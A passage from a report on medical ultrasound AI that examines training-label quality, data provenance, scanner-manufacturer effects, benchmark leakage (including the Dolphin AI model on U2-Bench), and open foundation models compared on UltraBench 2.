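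Report text is plentiful, but Yang and colleagues found that the saved images do not support everything in it. A reader's opinion is quick to get and can cover every image, but it cannot show that a system is better than the reader, because every disagreement counts against the system.

Label errors can raise or lower a measured score. For example, if 200 of 1,000 lumps are cancers, a system whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90% would flag 180 cancers and 80 harmless lumps. But the labels might come from a reader who calls 20 of the cancers harmless and 40 of the harmless lumps cancer.

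If the reader's errors are unrelated to the system's, the system flags 90% of the 180 correctly labelled cancers (162) and 10% of the 40 harmless lumps labelled as cancer (4). Its measured sensitivity is 166 out of 220, or 75%. But both may misjudge the same lumps, particularly if the system was trained on that reader's opinions. In the extreme case, the system misses the same 20 cancers as the reader and flags all 40 of the reader's false alarms, so its measured sensitivity is 100%.

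| | Correct labels | Reader's errors unrelated to the system's | Reader and system make the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 90% (180 of 200) | 75% (166 of 220) | 100% (220 of 220) |
| Measured specificity | 90% (720 of 800) | 88% (686 of 780) | 95% (740 of 780) |

In both cases, the reader is wrong about only 6% of the lumps. An outsider who knows this error rate but not who made the labels cannot tell whether the published figures are too low or too high.

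### Labels and text from other models

Models increasingly label training images in place of human readers. *Significant reduction in manual annotation costs in ultrasound medical image database construction* describes a project in which a model gradually took over the labelling of thyroid images from junior doctors, replacing them completely by the fifth round. The model's accuracy was 76.9%, against 73.85% for the junior doctors, so the switch probably did no harm, but roughly a quarter of such labels are wrong unless someone more experienced corrects them. The record should show which labels came from a model and who reviewed them.

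Generated text, such as the questions and answers in EchoVLM's training data, needs to be traced in the same way. A model that rewrites a report can add a finding that is in neither the image nor the report, and a model trained on that text then learns the error. To trace it, an outsider needs to know which model and version wrote the text, what prompt was used, and whether the model had the image, the report or both. The number of items a person checked and the number they rejected also matter. If the same model writes both the training text and the test answers, the system gets credit for repeating that model's mistakes (see the last column of the table).

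### A worked example from five American hospitals

Triple-negative breast cancer lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, and on ultrasound it can look like a harmless cyst. In *Training AI to Improve Distinction of Triple-Negative Invasive Breast Cancer*, Berg, Bandos and colleagues (2026) collected scans from five US academic centres to train Koios DS to tell the two apart. The images are not public because they went into a commercial product, but the paper is detailed enough to fill in most of a provenance record.

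| Step | What Berg and colleagues report | What an outsider still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,786 masses, one per patient; the benign ones came from screening ultrasound or mammography cases | When the scans took place |
| Machines | At least seven manufacturers; flat probes of 12 megahertz or more | How many cancers and benign masses came from each make |
| Frames | Perpendicular views of each mass | Who chose the frames |
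| Editing | Removal of patients' identities | Whether the images had calipers, and whether anyone erased them |
| Labels | Biopsy or needle aspiration for all 497 cancers and 520 benign masses; at least one year of follow-up for the other 754 | How many of the 754 had only the minimum year |
| Exclusions | 14 masses larger than 20 mm and one upload of normal images from another part of the breast | How many suitable masses the centres did not submit |

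The exclusions left 1,771 masses, 1,446 for training and 325 for testing. Someone noticed the wrong upload because the images showed normal tissue, but a mix-up between two masses in the same breast would be much harder to spot.

The labels look sound. If Berg and colleagues had required a needle sample for every mass, they would have lost the 754 of 1,274 benign masses that had only follow-up, and the share of cancers would have risen from 28% to 49%. Follow-up probably missed few cancers. In earlier studies that they cite, 17 of 4,364 "probably benign" masses on screening ultrasound turned out to be cancer within two years. At that rate, about three of the 754 would have been cancers at the first scan, and follow-up should have revealed most of those. Still, one hidden cancer that Koios DS had cleared would lower its sensitivity from 97.9% (93 of the 95 cancers in the test set) to 96.9%.

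The case mix needs more caution. The researchers deliberately collected triple-negative cancers, which make up 475 of the 497 cancers. The cancers were also larger than the benign masses (58% were over 1 cm, against 23%) and more often caused symptoms (41% against 18%). These differences may make the two groups easier to separate than they would be among women without symptoms, although size and symptoms are real clinical clues and so not shortcuts in the strict sense. The paper's list of cancer types also adds up to 498, one more than the stated total, and only someone with the case list could explain why.

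The record also covers only a small part of Koios DS's training data. The model had already been trained on more than a million breast images, and the paper reports little about them except that pathology had confirmed the diagnoses. The paper also does not name the five centres. Its five breast radiologist authors work in Pittsburgh, at the University of Southern California, and at New York University, Yale and Columbia, so those are probably the five. None of them would be suitable for externally validating the updated product.

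### Whether more hospitals and manufacturers help

Developers often advertise how many hospitals supplied their data. In the largest ultrasound comparison found for this report, a team led by WenWen Xu collected scans of 10,023 patients with thyroid nodules from 208 hospitals in China, made on scanners from 12 manufacturers. According to *Generalizability and Diagnostic Performance of AI Models for Thyroid US* (2023), the best model for classifying nodules had trained on a mix of manufacturers, and the best one for outlining them had trained on nationwide data. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that in classification the nationwide model had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 on every regional test set, while a model trained only on inland hospitals had 0.64 on both the east coast and the nationwide sets. But the nationwide model probably trained on more images as well as more varied ones,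 so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from variety.

In a British study of mammograms, which are breast X-rays, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) tested how the scanner's manufacturer affects AI performance. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* describes three models trained to recognise dense breasts, each on images of the same number of women, 2,169. One model had only Hologic images, one only General Electric images, and one an equal mix of Hologic, General Electric and Siemens images. The Hologic model had an AUC of 0.98 on Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on General Electric, which is little better than guessing. Five more Hologic models, trained on different women, all scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on Hologic images, so an unlucky choice of patients does not explain the drop.

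The mixed model did best overall, but the General Electric model beat it on General Electric images. A hospital with only one make of machine might be better off with a model trained on that make, at least until it buys a new machine. The labels in this study came from commercial software, not from radiologists, and if that software measures density differently on each make, some of the drop in performance comes from the labels. The details may not carry over to ultrasound, but the general pattern probably does, since Kumar and Blaivas report that ultrasound models often get much worse on another manufacturer's images, and worse again on handheld scanners.

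A dataset can include scanners from many manufacturers and still come mostly from one. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model*, a study of ovarian masses, drew on 23 Chinese hospitals and nine manufacturers, but 65.9% of its 2,381 patients were scanned on General Electric machines. Four of the manufacturers together accounted for only 22 patients. Adding hospitals can make shortcuts worse if each hospital has a different make of scanner and a different proportion of cancers. The Hawaii researchers guarded against this by matching women with and without cancer on the make of scanner. Developers who cannot do the same can at least publish the number of patients with and without the disease for each hospital and each make of scanner.

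## Checking that a benchmark score is independent of the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which developers compare their models. A good score suggests that a model will work on new patients, but only if the test cases were new to the model. Researchers call it leakage when information from the test cases reaches the model during training, and it makes the score too high. Leakage is usually accidental, and a careful developer can miss it because copies of the same ultrasound image often appear in several public datasets.

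### How test cases get into the training data

One examination produces many frames of the same lump. If a developer shuffles all the images before dividing them, frames of the same lump end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can recognise the lump instead of diagnosing it. The thyroid benchmark TG3K has this flaw. The risk is greatest with videos. A lung clip from the COVID-19 pandemic can hold dozens of almost identical frames, so a collection with thousands of images may come from few patients. Still images also carry this risk. The public breast dataset that *HoVer-Trans* (2022) introduces has 2,405 images of 1,202 patients, an average of two per patient.

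Exact or near-exact copies of an image cause the same problem, even when the patient is unknown. An operator may save a frame twice, or save it once without calipers and once with them.

Researchers also build large datasets by combining smaller public ones, usually under a new name. A developer can then train on one of the smaller datasets and test on the large one without realising that it contains the training data.

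Leakage through pretraining is the hardest kind to check, because the test dataset can be among the millions of images used to train a foundation model. Pretraining without labels does not give the model the answers, but it still trains the model on the test images. Radhachandran and colleagues looked for this overlap in the 12 datasets of UltraBench 2. They found four of the 12 in the pretraining data of OpenUS, two in that of SAMUS and none in that of Deblurring MIM. They could not check EchoCare, USFM or TinyUSFM because the release descriptions do not list the pretraining datasets. Yet EchoCare's developers call their model fully open, and the survey by Alsharid and colleagues lists USFM's training data as public, so neither description guarantees that an outsider can check for leakage.

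### Duplicates in a popular breast dataset

BUSI contains 780 breast images of 600 women scanned at a hospital in Cairo. One team published a list of its duplicate images. Later, in *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound*, Al Shafi, Zunayed and colleagues (2026) measured how much the duplicates matter for testing. They first discarded 19 images because copies of the same picture had different labels, so at least one label in each group was probably wrong. Of the other 761 images, 327 were duplicates, in 145 groups of two to seven copies.

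They then randomly assigned 70% of the images to training and 15% to testing, as many earlier users of such datasets would have done. Across 1,000 repetitions, an average of 37 of the 115 test images (32.5%) had a duplicate in the training set. In BUSI-WHU, a newer dataset from Wuhan, 14.7% of the test images had either a duplicate or another image of the same patient in the training set.

In their own experiments, Al Shafi and colleagues kept each group of duplicates within one set. Their model scored 72.9 out of 100 on BUSI, measured as the area shared by its outline and the expert's, divided by the total area the two cover. A higher score from a random split of BUSI doesn't show that a model is better. Some leakage may remain even in the cleaned version, because different pictures of the same woman's lump don't count as duplicates and can end up in different sets. The team avoided this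 problem on BUSI-WHU by using the table of patients that comes with it.

### How much overlap changes a score

If c is the share of test cases that the model saw during training, then:

observed score = c × score on seen cases + (1 − c) × score on unseen cases

Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of the breast images it has seen and 75% of those it hasn't. On a random split of BUSI, where the share of seen test images, c, is 0.325, its accuracy would be 81.5%. Without the duplicates, the same model's accuracy would be 75%, which is the figure a clinic needs.

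An outsider usually has only the observed score and has to estimate the accuracy on unseen cases from it. Suppose a model has an observed accuracy of 0.68, an overlap of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.95 on the seen cases. The seen cases contribute 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the observed accuracy. The remaining 0.49 comes from the other 80% of cases, so the accuracy on those is 0.49 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.61. If the overlap were 0.4, the accuracy on unseen cases would be 0.50.

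The formula works for accuracy and other scores that are averages over cases, but not for the AUC, which compares pairs of cases. It is also correct only if the seen cases would be as hard as the rest had the model not seen them. The main difficulty is that outsiders seldom know c or the score on seen cases. They can still work out a lower limit. Accuracy on the seen cases cannot exceed 1, so accuracy on the unseen cases is at least (observed − c) ÷ (1 − c).

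### Dolphin and U2-Bench

Dolphin AI, a Chinese start-up, builds vision-language models for ultrasound. Its *Dolphin v1.0 Technical Report* (2025) introduces Dolphin v1.0 and Dolphin R1, a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Dolphin R1 scored 0.5835 out of 1 on a benchmark called U2-Bench. The highest-scoring model from another developer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.2968.

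The benchmark, *U2-BENCH* (Le, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comes from Dolphin AI, the company whose model ranks first on it. It contains 7,241 cases from 40 existing datasets and covers 15 parts of the body and eight tasks. Eleven of its 21 authors give Dolphin AI as an affiliation. Ten of the 21, including two with other affiliations, also co-wrote the Dolphin report, and that report's two project leaders are the first and last authors of the benchmark paper. U2-BENCH went online in May 2025, four months before the first Dolphin report. Le and colleagues state their affiliations openly, and the field needed a benchmark. But the company chose the cases, the question wording and the scoring method, and it knew all of these before it published its model. Readers of the news could easily miss the connection. In a press release, Get News' *ICLR 2026*, Dolphin AI called the benchmark a "landmark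 evaluation standard" and reported its own model's first place in the third person.

#### What Dolphin learned from

Dolphin AI is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with public weights, further trained on about two million items. The items came from ultrasound textbooks and guidelines, public ultrasound datasets, general collections of text and images, and questions and answers generated by GPT and DeepSeek. The generated text is unlikely to contain benchmark images, but the public ultrasound datasets might, because U2-Bench also consists of cases from existing datasets, most of them public.

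Only the first and third versions of the report describe this material. In the first, Dolphin AI devotes a section to public ultrasound datasets and writes that it collected "a substantial number" of them. In the third, it calls the material "diagnostic-oriented" in the data section and mentions public repositories only in the introduction. The first version is more useful for finding leakage, but it is still not enough, because it lists four of the general collections and none of the ultrasound datasets.

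The training data and U2-Bench probably overlap. Alsharid and colleagues found only 72 public ultrasound datasets, and 25 of those are among U2-Bench's 40 sources. A developer who collects a substantial number of public datasets would have to exclude those 25 deliberately to avoid overlap. Dolphin AI also turned the datasets' labels into questions with fixed answers, and for Dolphin R1 it added a final training stage that rewards correct answers to such questions. If any benchmark cases were in this material, the model was trained on their answers as well as their images.

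Dolphin AI could have used the same datasets and removed the benchmark cases first, but neither version of the report describes this. The first version describes the filtering in some detail: other AI models checked answers for relevance, accuracy and consistency, simple rules removed badly formatted items, and doctors reviewed samples in three rounds. These steps improve the quality of the training data, but none of them would remove a good image just because it is also in the benchmark.

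To limit leakage, Le and colleagues built U2-Bench by sampling patients rather than images. This helps with repeated frames within the benchmark, but it cannot prevent leakage when a model has trained on the source datasets. For example, U2-Bench has 318 cases from COVID-BLUES, a public collection of lung ultrasound scans that still contains other frames of the same patients.

Removing the benchmark cases from the training data by file name would not be enough either. U2-Bench takes 210 cases from BUSI. If these are a random sample of BUSI's images, the duplicate rate that Al Shafi and colleagues measured implies that about 70 have a copy among the remaining images. Another 752 cases, a tenth of the benchmark, come from FPUS23, which contains scans of an artificial fetus. FPUS23 therefore cannot be split by patient, and any two of its images of the same view may be nearly identical.

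#### Does Dolphin lead on every task?

Dolphin AI writes in the introduction to its report that its model "outperforms all compared methods across the eight diverse ultrasound tasks", but the report's table of results contradicts this.

| Task | Cases in U2-Bench | Dolphin R1 | Best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (accuracy) | 1,411 | 0.6819 | 0.6815 (USFM-ViT) |
| Recognising the view (accuracy) | 1,588 | 0.694 | 0.479 (USFM-ViT) |
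| Locating a lesion (accuracy) | 503 | 0.478 | 0.300 (InternVL3) |
| Locating an organ (accuracy) | 1,918 | 0.600 | 0.271 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Locating a landmark (accuracy) | 500 | 0.508 | 0.252 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Estimating a measurement (error, lower is better) | 521 | 0.243 | 0.125 (Qwen-Max) |
| Writing a report (word overlap, out of 100) | 600 | 3.2 | 7.5 (DeepSeek-VL2) |
| Writing a caption (word overlap, out of 100) | 200 | 54.1 | 33.8 (GPT-4o) |

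Ten models from other developers have a smaller error than Dolphin R1 on measurements, and nine score higher on reports. Dolphin AI concedes later in the report that these two tasks are weak points. They have little effect on the total score because U2-Bench weights each task by its number of cases, and together they make up about 15% of the weight. Diagnosis, view recognition and organ location make up 68%.

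USFM-ViT and Dolphin R1 are effectively tied on diagnosis, with accuracies that differ by less than one case in 1,411. USFM-ViT is an ultrasound model, whereas most of the others are general-purpose models with little or no special training in ultrasound. Its total is low only because it did just two of the eight tasks. Le and colleagues leave it out of their own table, so Dolphin's lead on diagnosis looks much larger there than in the company's report.

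Dolphin reportedly scored twice as high as its nearest rival, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.2968, was not far above the 0.2125 that random guessing scores on U2-Bench. GPT-5, which Le and colleagues added later, scored 0.3250. These models are from 2025, so the table doesn't show how Dolphin compares with current ones.

Part of Dolphin's lead probably comes from training on the kind of answer the test requires. In U2-Bench, models give the position of a lesion or organ in words such as "upper left", and Dolphin AI trained its model to describe lesions in just this way. This training is legitimate, but it may explain much of the gap on the location tasks, where the best other models got fewer than a third of the cases right. All 500 landmark cases come from a single public dataset, and all 200 captions come from the artificial fetus. A model trained on other images from those two datasets would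 have learned how they are labelled, even if it had never seen the test cases.

Le and colleagues instead write that closed models lead because their developers have larger proprietary datasets. This explanation does not fit the first version of the Dolphin report, in which all the ultrasound scans come from textbooks and public datasets.

#### What the Dolphin score can support

Dolphin AI may have removed every benchmark case from the training data without mentioning it, so the missing description is not evidence of leakage.

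Because the total score is roughly an average over cases, the formula gives a rough estimate of the overlap needed to explain the result. Even if Dolphin R1 had answered every case it saw in training perfectly, it would need to have seen 38% of the benchmark for its score on the rest to fall to GPT-5's 0.3250. If its score on the seen cases was less than perfect, the overlap would have to be larger. A few duplicates therefore cannot account for Dolphin's lead, but training on most of the source datasets without removing the test cases could. The weak reports are some evidence against wholesale memorisation, because all 600 report cases come from one public dataset, and a model that had memorised those reports in the benchmark's English wording would have scored far more than 3.2.

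The Dolphin AI report provides neither the model's weights nor its training data, and Le and colleagues class the model as closed, unlike She and Lu's EchoVLM.

The sources give different names for the Dolphin model that holds the record. The company's report lists 0.5835 as the score of Dolphin R1 and 0.5390 as the score of Dolphin v1.0, but the benchmark paper and the press release list 0.5835 as the score of "Dolphin-V1". Dolphin-V1's scores on the individual tasks match R1's, so the model was probably just renamed, but a buyer would need to ask which model the product contains.

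The question matters in practice because the third version of the report also claims that the model is deployed on ultrasound devices. U2-Bench consists of single saved frames, so even a score free of leakage would not show how well the model works during a live scan, when the operator is moving the probe.

### How to keep the test independent

The minimum is to split the data by patient, with all of a patient's images, including those from later visits, in the same set. This works only if the patient numbers are right. When Al Shafi and colleagues searched BUSI-WHU for duplicates, they found matching images under two patient numbers, which a split by patient would have treated as images of different patients.

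Their search is simple enough for any developer to copy. They shrank each image to a greyscale thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels, compared every pair within a dataset and treated two images as duplicates if their correlation was 0.98 or higher. This would probably miss a cropped or mirrored copy, so a search that includes such changes is safer. They also published the list of images in each set, so others can confirm that no group of duplicates is split between sets.

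Developers who have several public datasets can keep some of them out of training entirely. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* used six datasets for training, removed duplicates, and reserved two others, BUSI and the liver collection AULI, for the final test. It did not use those two even to choose between model versions. This is better than splitting each dataset into training and test sets, provided that the duplicate search also compares the reserved datasets with the training ones.

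If overlap is unavoidable, the developer can report scores on seen and unseen cases separately. Radhachandran and colleagues do something similar by marking the results for which a model's pretraining did not include the test dataset. Dolphin AI could remove most of the doubt about its score by listing its ultrasound datasets and reporting the score on cases from other sources.

A sealed test set gives stronger protection. The organiser keeps the images and answers private and runs each model on them, or sends out the images without the answers. U2-Bench is not sealed. Anyone can download its images and labels from Dolphin AI's *U2-BENCH* page, so later models may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Sealing also requires an organiser that does not enter its own model, and a limit on the number of attempts. A developer who can submit a hundred versions and keep the best one is fitting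 the model to the test, even without seeing the answers.

The surest method is to test on scans made after the training ended, because the training data cannot include them. The tester needs the date of the last training data and should exclude patients who had earlier scans at a hospital that supplied data. If the new scans come from such a hospital, the test is free of leakage but is not an external validation. If the developer updates the model, then before relying on the old result, the tester needs to know whether the update used scans from the test period.

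## Rebuilding a model from public data

Outsiders without the weights or the original scans can still attempt an open reproduction. They gather public datasets, check the licences, remove duplicates, pretrain a new model by a published method, adapt it to particular tasks and compare it with other models. Three groups have recently built general ultrasound models largely in this way. Their results mainly show how well the methods work on public images, because none of the groups copied a particular closed product.

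### Gathering the images

Public datasets do not always stay public. For *USF-MAE*, Megahed, Ducharme and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier collection of 43 datasets but could use only 36. Some of the other seven had gone offline or been restricted by their owners, and others repeated data already in the collection, sometimes under a different name. The team added ten datasets, for a total of 46, and removed duplicates one dataset at a time, which can miss individual images that two datasets share. The thumbnail search that Al Shafi and colleagues ran on BUSI would catch more of them.

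Each dataset also has its own licence. Radhachandran and colleagues list seven of the 12 datasets in UltraBench 2 under licences that allow commercial use, three under licences that forbid it and two under research agreements. Two of the licences also forbid sharing altered copies, so for those datasets UltraBench 2 supplies software that prepares the images on the user's computer.

The size of a collection depends heavily on how many video frames the developers keep. Megahed and colleagues kept three frames per second for *USF-MAE* and got 374,192 images. *OpenUS* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 308,584 images from 42 datasets and set four datasets aside for testing. *US-JEPA* (Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues, 2026) gives its total as about 4.73 million frames from 49 datasets in the introduction and 5.12 million from 50 in the data section. Either total is more than ten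 times the size of the USF-MAE collection, though the number of datasets is almost the same. About four-fifths of the US-JEPA frames come from videos. To stop the largest video collections from dominating, the US-JEPA team treated every dataset as having at most 50,000 images when drawing training examples.

The USF-MAE collection has no such limit, so heart images dominate it. According to its list of datasets, they make up 61% of the total, and one heart dataset alone supplies 30%. About 1% of the images show human breasts, and three times as many show pigs' spinal cords.

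### Pretraining by filling in hidden pixels

USF-MAE learned by masked autoencoding, which needs no labels because the image itself supplies the right answer. For each image, the training program goes through these steps:

1. It resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. It hides a quarter of the patches, 49 of them, at random.
3. A network called the encoder receives the other 147 patches with their positions and turns each into a list of 768 numbers.
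4. A smaller network, the decoder, receives those lists and a blank placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts every hidden pixel.
5. The program compares the predictions with the real pixels and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error.

The error is the average of (predicted − real)² over the hidden pixels. If two hidden pixels have brightnesses of 100 and 120 and the decoder predicts 110 and 115, the error is (100 + 25) ÷ 2 = 62.5. After training both parts on many images, the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder as the foundation model. The idea is that an encoder can help restore the missing part of a kidney only if its weights contain some information about what kidneys look like.

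Computing power is not the main obstacle to an open reproduction of a model the size of USF-MAE. The released version that Megahed and colleagues tested took 26.5 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card, which is little computing power by the standards of AI research.

The method's weakness is speckle, the random grain in ultrasound images. No network can predict the speckle in a hidden patch, but the training error still includes every grain predicted wrongly. Much of the training may therefore go toward fitting texture unrelated to the anatomy.

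### Pretraining by predicting a description

Latent prediction avoids this by predicting a description of the hidden patch instead of its pixels. Its best-known form is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which uses two encoders called the teacher and the student. The teacher receives the whole image and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its embedding. The student receives only part of the image. A third network, the predictor, takes the student's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the teacher's embeddings for those patches. Training adjusts the student and the predictor to bring the predicted embeddings closer to the teacher's. If the teacher gives nearly the same embedding to two patches of liver with different speckle, the student does not have to predict the grains.

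If training could change both encoders freely, they could produce the same numbers for every patch, which would reduce the error to zero but make the model useless. In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) prevent this by never training the teacher directly. Instead, they move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's after each step.

The US-JEPA team instead used an already trained model, URFM, as a teacher with fixed weights. This makes training simpler and more stable but weakens the claim to openness, because about half of URFM's million training images are proprietary. The US-JEPA paper describes the project as "relying exclusively on publicly accessible data", which is true of the images the team collected and of URFM's weights, but not of all the images used to train URFM. Outsiders can repeat US-JEPA's training but cannot trace everything URFM contributed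 to the result.

OpenUS combines the two approaches by training a student model both to match a slowly changing teacher model and to fill in hidden pixels. When Zheng and colleagues left out the pixel task, the overlap score for thyroid nodule outlines fell from 82.7 to 79.1, so predicting pixels can help when the final task is to draw a precise boundary.

Munim and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of the two methods, using each to train the same network on the same 525,000 heart videos with the same amount of computing. The latent version's estimates of ejection fraction were off by an average of 5.97 percentage points, against 8.15 for the pixel version. It also recognised 85.5% of standard heart views, against 40.4%, but this second result needs some caution because the shared test setup may suit latent prediction better than other methods. Two outside models, which had learned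 by other methods from more videos, also recognised only about 42% of the views.

### Adapting the model and comparing it fairly

A pretrained encoder cannot make a diagnosis until developers add a final layer and train it on labelled examples. They can keep the encoder frozen while they do this (linear probing) or adjust its weights as well (fine-tuning). Linear probing shows what the encoder learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning usually gives better results, so it is closer to what a hospital would use.

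Most of the scores below are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

A system with a PPV of 69% and a sensitivity of 90% has an F1 of 78%. For more than two categories, researchers usually calculate an F1 for each one and take the plain average, so that a rare tumour counts as much as a common one.

Comparisons between models used to mean little because each developer chose its own tests. Adam Tupper and Christian Gagné of Université Laval published UltraBench in 2025 to fix this. It includes seven classification tasks, seven outlining tasks, and code that prepares the images and splits them into training and test sets. The US-JEPA team used eight classification tasks, including two it added for breast and thyroid.

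UltraBench 2 has 21 tasks and standardises more. Every tester gets the same test images at the same size, the same list of training cases and the same scoring program. No task has more than 1,000 training examples, counted as patients, videos or images depending on the labels. Testers can still choose how they train. All the test datasets are public, so the organisers rely on developers to keep them out of pretraining.

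### How the open models scored

USF-MAE reached an F1 of 81.6 out of 100 on breast lumps, 79.6 on ovarian images and 82.4 on digestive tract tumours. A network of the same type, pretrained on everyday photographs, reached 68.4, 74.7 and 80.6. This suggests pretraining on ultrasound helped, especially on breast lumps.

These scores are hard to interpret because pretraining may have included the test data. Megahed and colleagues write that they kept all three test datasets out of pretraining, but all three are in their list of the 46 datasets, and the list adds up to the stated pretraining total of 374,192 only if they are included. Any advantage from this overlap may be small, because pretraining uses no diagnoses. Only a list of the files used in pretraining would show whether the test data were among them.

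The ovarian score also probably can't be compared with other published scores. Its precision, sensitivity and F1 are all exactly 79.6, which happens when researchers pool the eight categories before calculating, making all three equal to accuracy. Radhachandran and colleagues fine-tuned USF-MAE on the same dataset for UltraBench 2 and got 46.4 when they averaged the F1 scores of the eight categories. Their training setup also differed, but a model that recognises common tumours and misses rare ones would show this kind of gap.

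OpenUS did well in tests by its developers, Zheng and colleagues, who compared it mainly with USFM, a model pretrained on two million images, many of them private. UltraBench 2 later tested both models on three of the same datasets.

| Task | Developers' test: OpenUS | Developers' test: USFM | UltraBench 2: OpenUS | UltraBench 2: USFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining thyroid nodules (overlap) | 82.7 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
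| Outlining breast tumours (overlap) | 91.0 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Recognising fetal views (F1) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 84.8 | 87.0 |

The eight-point lead on the thyroid disappeared, and USFM moved ahead on fetal views. UltraBench 2 allows fewer training images, which may explain why most of the scores are lower but not why the order changed. Developers know how to get the best from their own model and may spend less time adjusting a rival's. UltraBench 2 used the same training settings for all models. Even so, OpenUS matched USFM overall with about a seventh of the images, which supports the developers' main point.

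US-JEPA has two versions, one of which ignores everything outside the fan-shaped picture. With the encoder frozen, one version or the other came first on five of the eight tasks. On the ovarian dataset, the better version scored 52.2 and URFM scored 42.7. Averaged over the eight tasks, the two versions scored 75.3 and 75.6, URFM 73.3 and USF-MAE 59.4. US-JEPA therefore improved on its teacher, URFM, by about two points, but it is unclear how well it would have done with a teacher trained only on public images. UltraBench 2 does not include US-JEPA, so there is no comparable fine-tuned score.

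### How much private data helps

UltraBench 2 is the best available test of the gap because it includes models pretrained on both kinds of data. The table shows F1 scores after fine-tuning. The first column is the average over eight diagnostic tasks, and the other two each show one of those tasks.

| Model | Pretraining images | Average | Breast cancer | Thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URFM, large | 1.0 million, about half private | 64.5 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
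| URFM, base | The same | 62.0 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| UltraFedFM | 1.0 million from 16 sites, mostly private | 61.7 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| OpenUS | About 300,000, public | 60.6 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| USF-MAE | 370,000, public | 60.0 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| DINOv3, large | 1.7 billion Instagram images | 58.3 | 73.5 | 66.4 |
| USFM | 2 million, public and private | 57.5 | 75.3 | 69.7 |
| EchoCare | 4.5 million, public or obtained on request | 54.9 | 66.8 | 58.6 |

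The best open model's average score is about four points below that of the best model trained on private data. Each average has a standard error of two to three points, so the true gap could be close to zero. The larger URFM also has six times as many weights as OpenUS. The base version of URFM is the same size as USF-MAE, and they are only two points apart.

The models differ more clearly on breast and thyroid cancer than in their average scores. The base version of URFM leads USF-MAE by 6.8 points on breast cancer and 9.3 on thyroid cancer, both well beyond the margin of error. Its data may explain part of this, because thyroid scans make up 44% of its pretraining images, compared with 5% for US-JEPA. But UltraFedFM also learned mostly from private scans, and scored below both open models on these two tasks. Radhachandran and colleagues think the main reason for URFM's lead was its training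 method, in which it learned to reproduce the embeddings of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images paired with text. They also suggest that private images may be higher quality.

Adding more public images does not seem to help much. EchoCare had more than ten times as many images as OpenUS but scored lower on all three measures. For outlining tumours, the top model in UltraBench 2 was a version of DINOv3, a model trained on ordinary photographs, so neither public nor private scans gave an advantage there.

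UltraBench 2 can include URFM only because URFM's developers released the weights. The comparisons leave out models such as LUMI and Koios DS, whose lead over open models could be larger than the gaps measured so far.

Munim and colleagues provide a rare comparison of a released model with an unreleased one. They trained the released model, EchoJEPA-L, on the 525,000 videos of MIMIC-IV-ECHO, which outsiders can obtain by agreement. They trained the unreleased model, EchoJEPA-G, on 18.1 million proprietary videos. In each test, they kept the encoders frozen and added layers of the same design.

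| Test | EchoJEPA-L (public data) | EchoJEPA-G (private data) |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction, Toronto (average error, points) | 5.97 | 4.26 |
| Ejection fraction, Chicago | 7.39 | 5.44 |
| Ejection fraction, Stanford | 5.76 | 3.97 |
| Ejection fraction in children, final layers trained on adults | 6.31 | 4.32 |
| Pressure in the right side of the heart, Toronto (average error, mmHg) | 5.01 | 4.54 |
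| Pressure in the right side of the heart, Chicago | 5.05 | 4.91 |
| Recognising the view, all labels | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Recognising the view, 1% of labels | 57.6% | 78.6% |

The public model's error in ejection fraction is 36% to 46% larger than the private model's, which could matter for patients. The two models are close on heart pressure in Chicago and on recognising views with all the labels. The private model was trained on 34 times as many videos, but its network was also nearly four times as large and had an extra round of training on sharper images. Munim and colleagues did not train the large network on the public videos or the smaller one on the private videos, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the data.

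### A standard method on a national archive

In *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models*, Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues (2025) built UltraDINO from a large private archive of pregnancy scans from three of Denmark's five regions. They pretrained it on two million randomly chosen images using DINOv2, an established teacher-and-student method for photographs, with hardly any changes. They then tested the model on public datasets from Spain, Brazil and China.

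The team mainly compared UltraDINO with the original DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million photographs. With both encoders frozen, UltraDINO scored 95.1 for recognising standard fetal views and DINOv2 scored 76.6. When the team trained each model to outline fetal organs from only 20 labelled images, UltraDINO scored 74.2 and DINOv2 scored 69.1. With 942 labelled images, the scores were almost equal (79.5 and 79.3), so pretraining on the right kind of scan is most valuable when labels are scarce. Fine-tuning the encoders also reduced the gap on fetal views to half a point. Using more photographs did not help iBOT, a related method, which did slightly worse on fetal views with 12.5 million photographs than with one million.

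Outsiders can get the UltraDINO code, but not the scans. In the published peer review, a reviewer of Ambsdorf and colleagues' paper reports that the team will share the model's weights only with researchers who have permission to use the underlying data. This protects the patients, but a foreign hospital must get approval to use the Danish archive before it can test UltraDINO.

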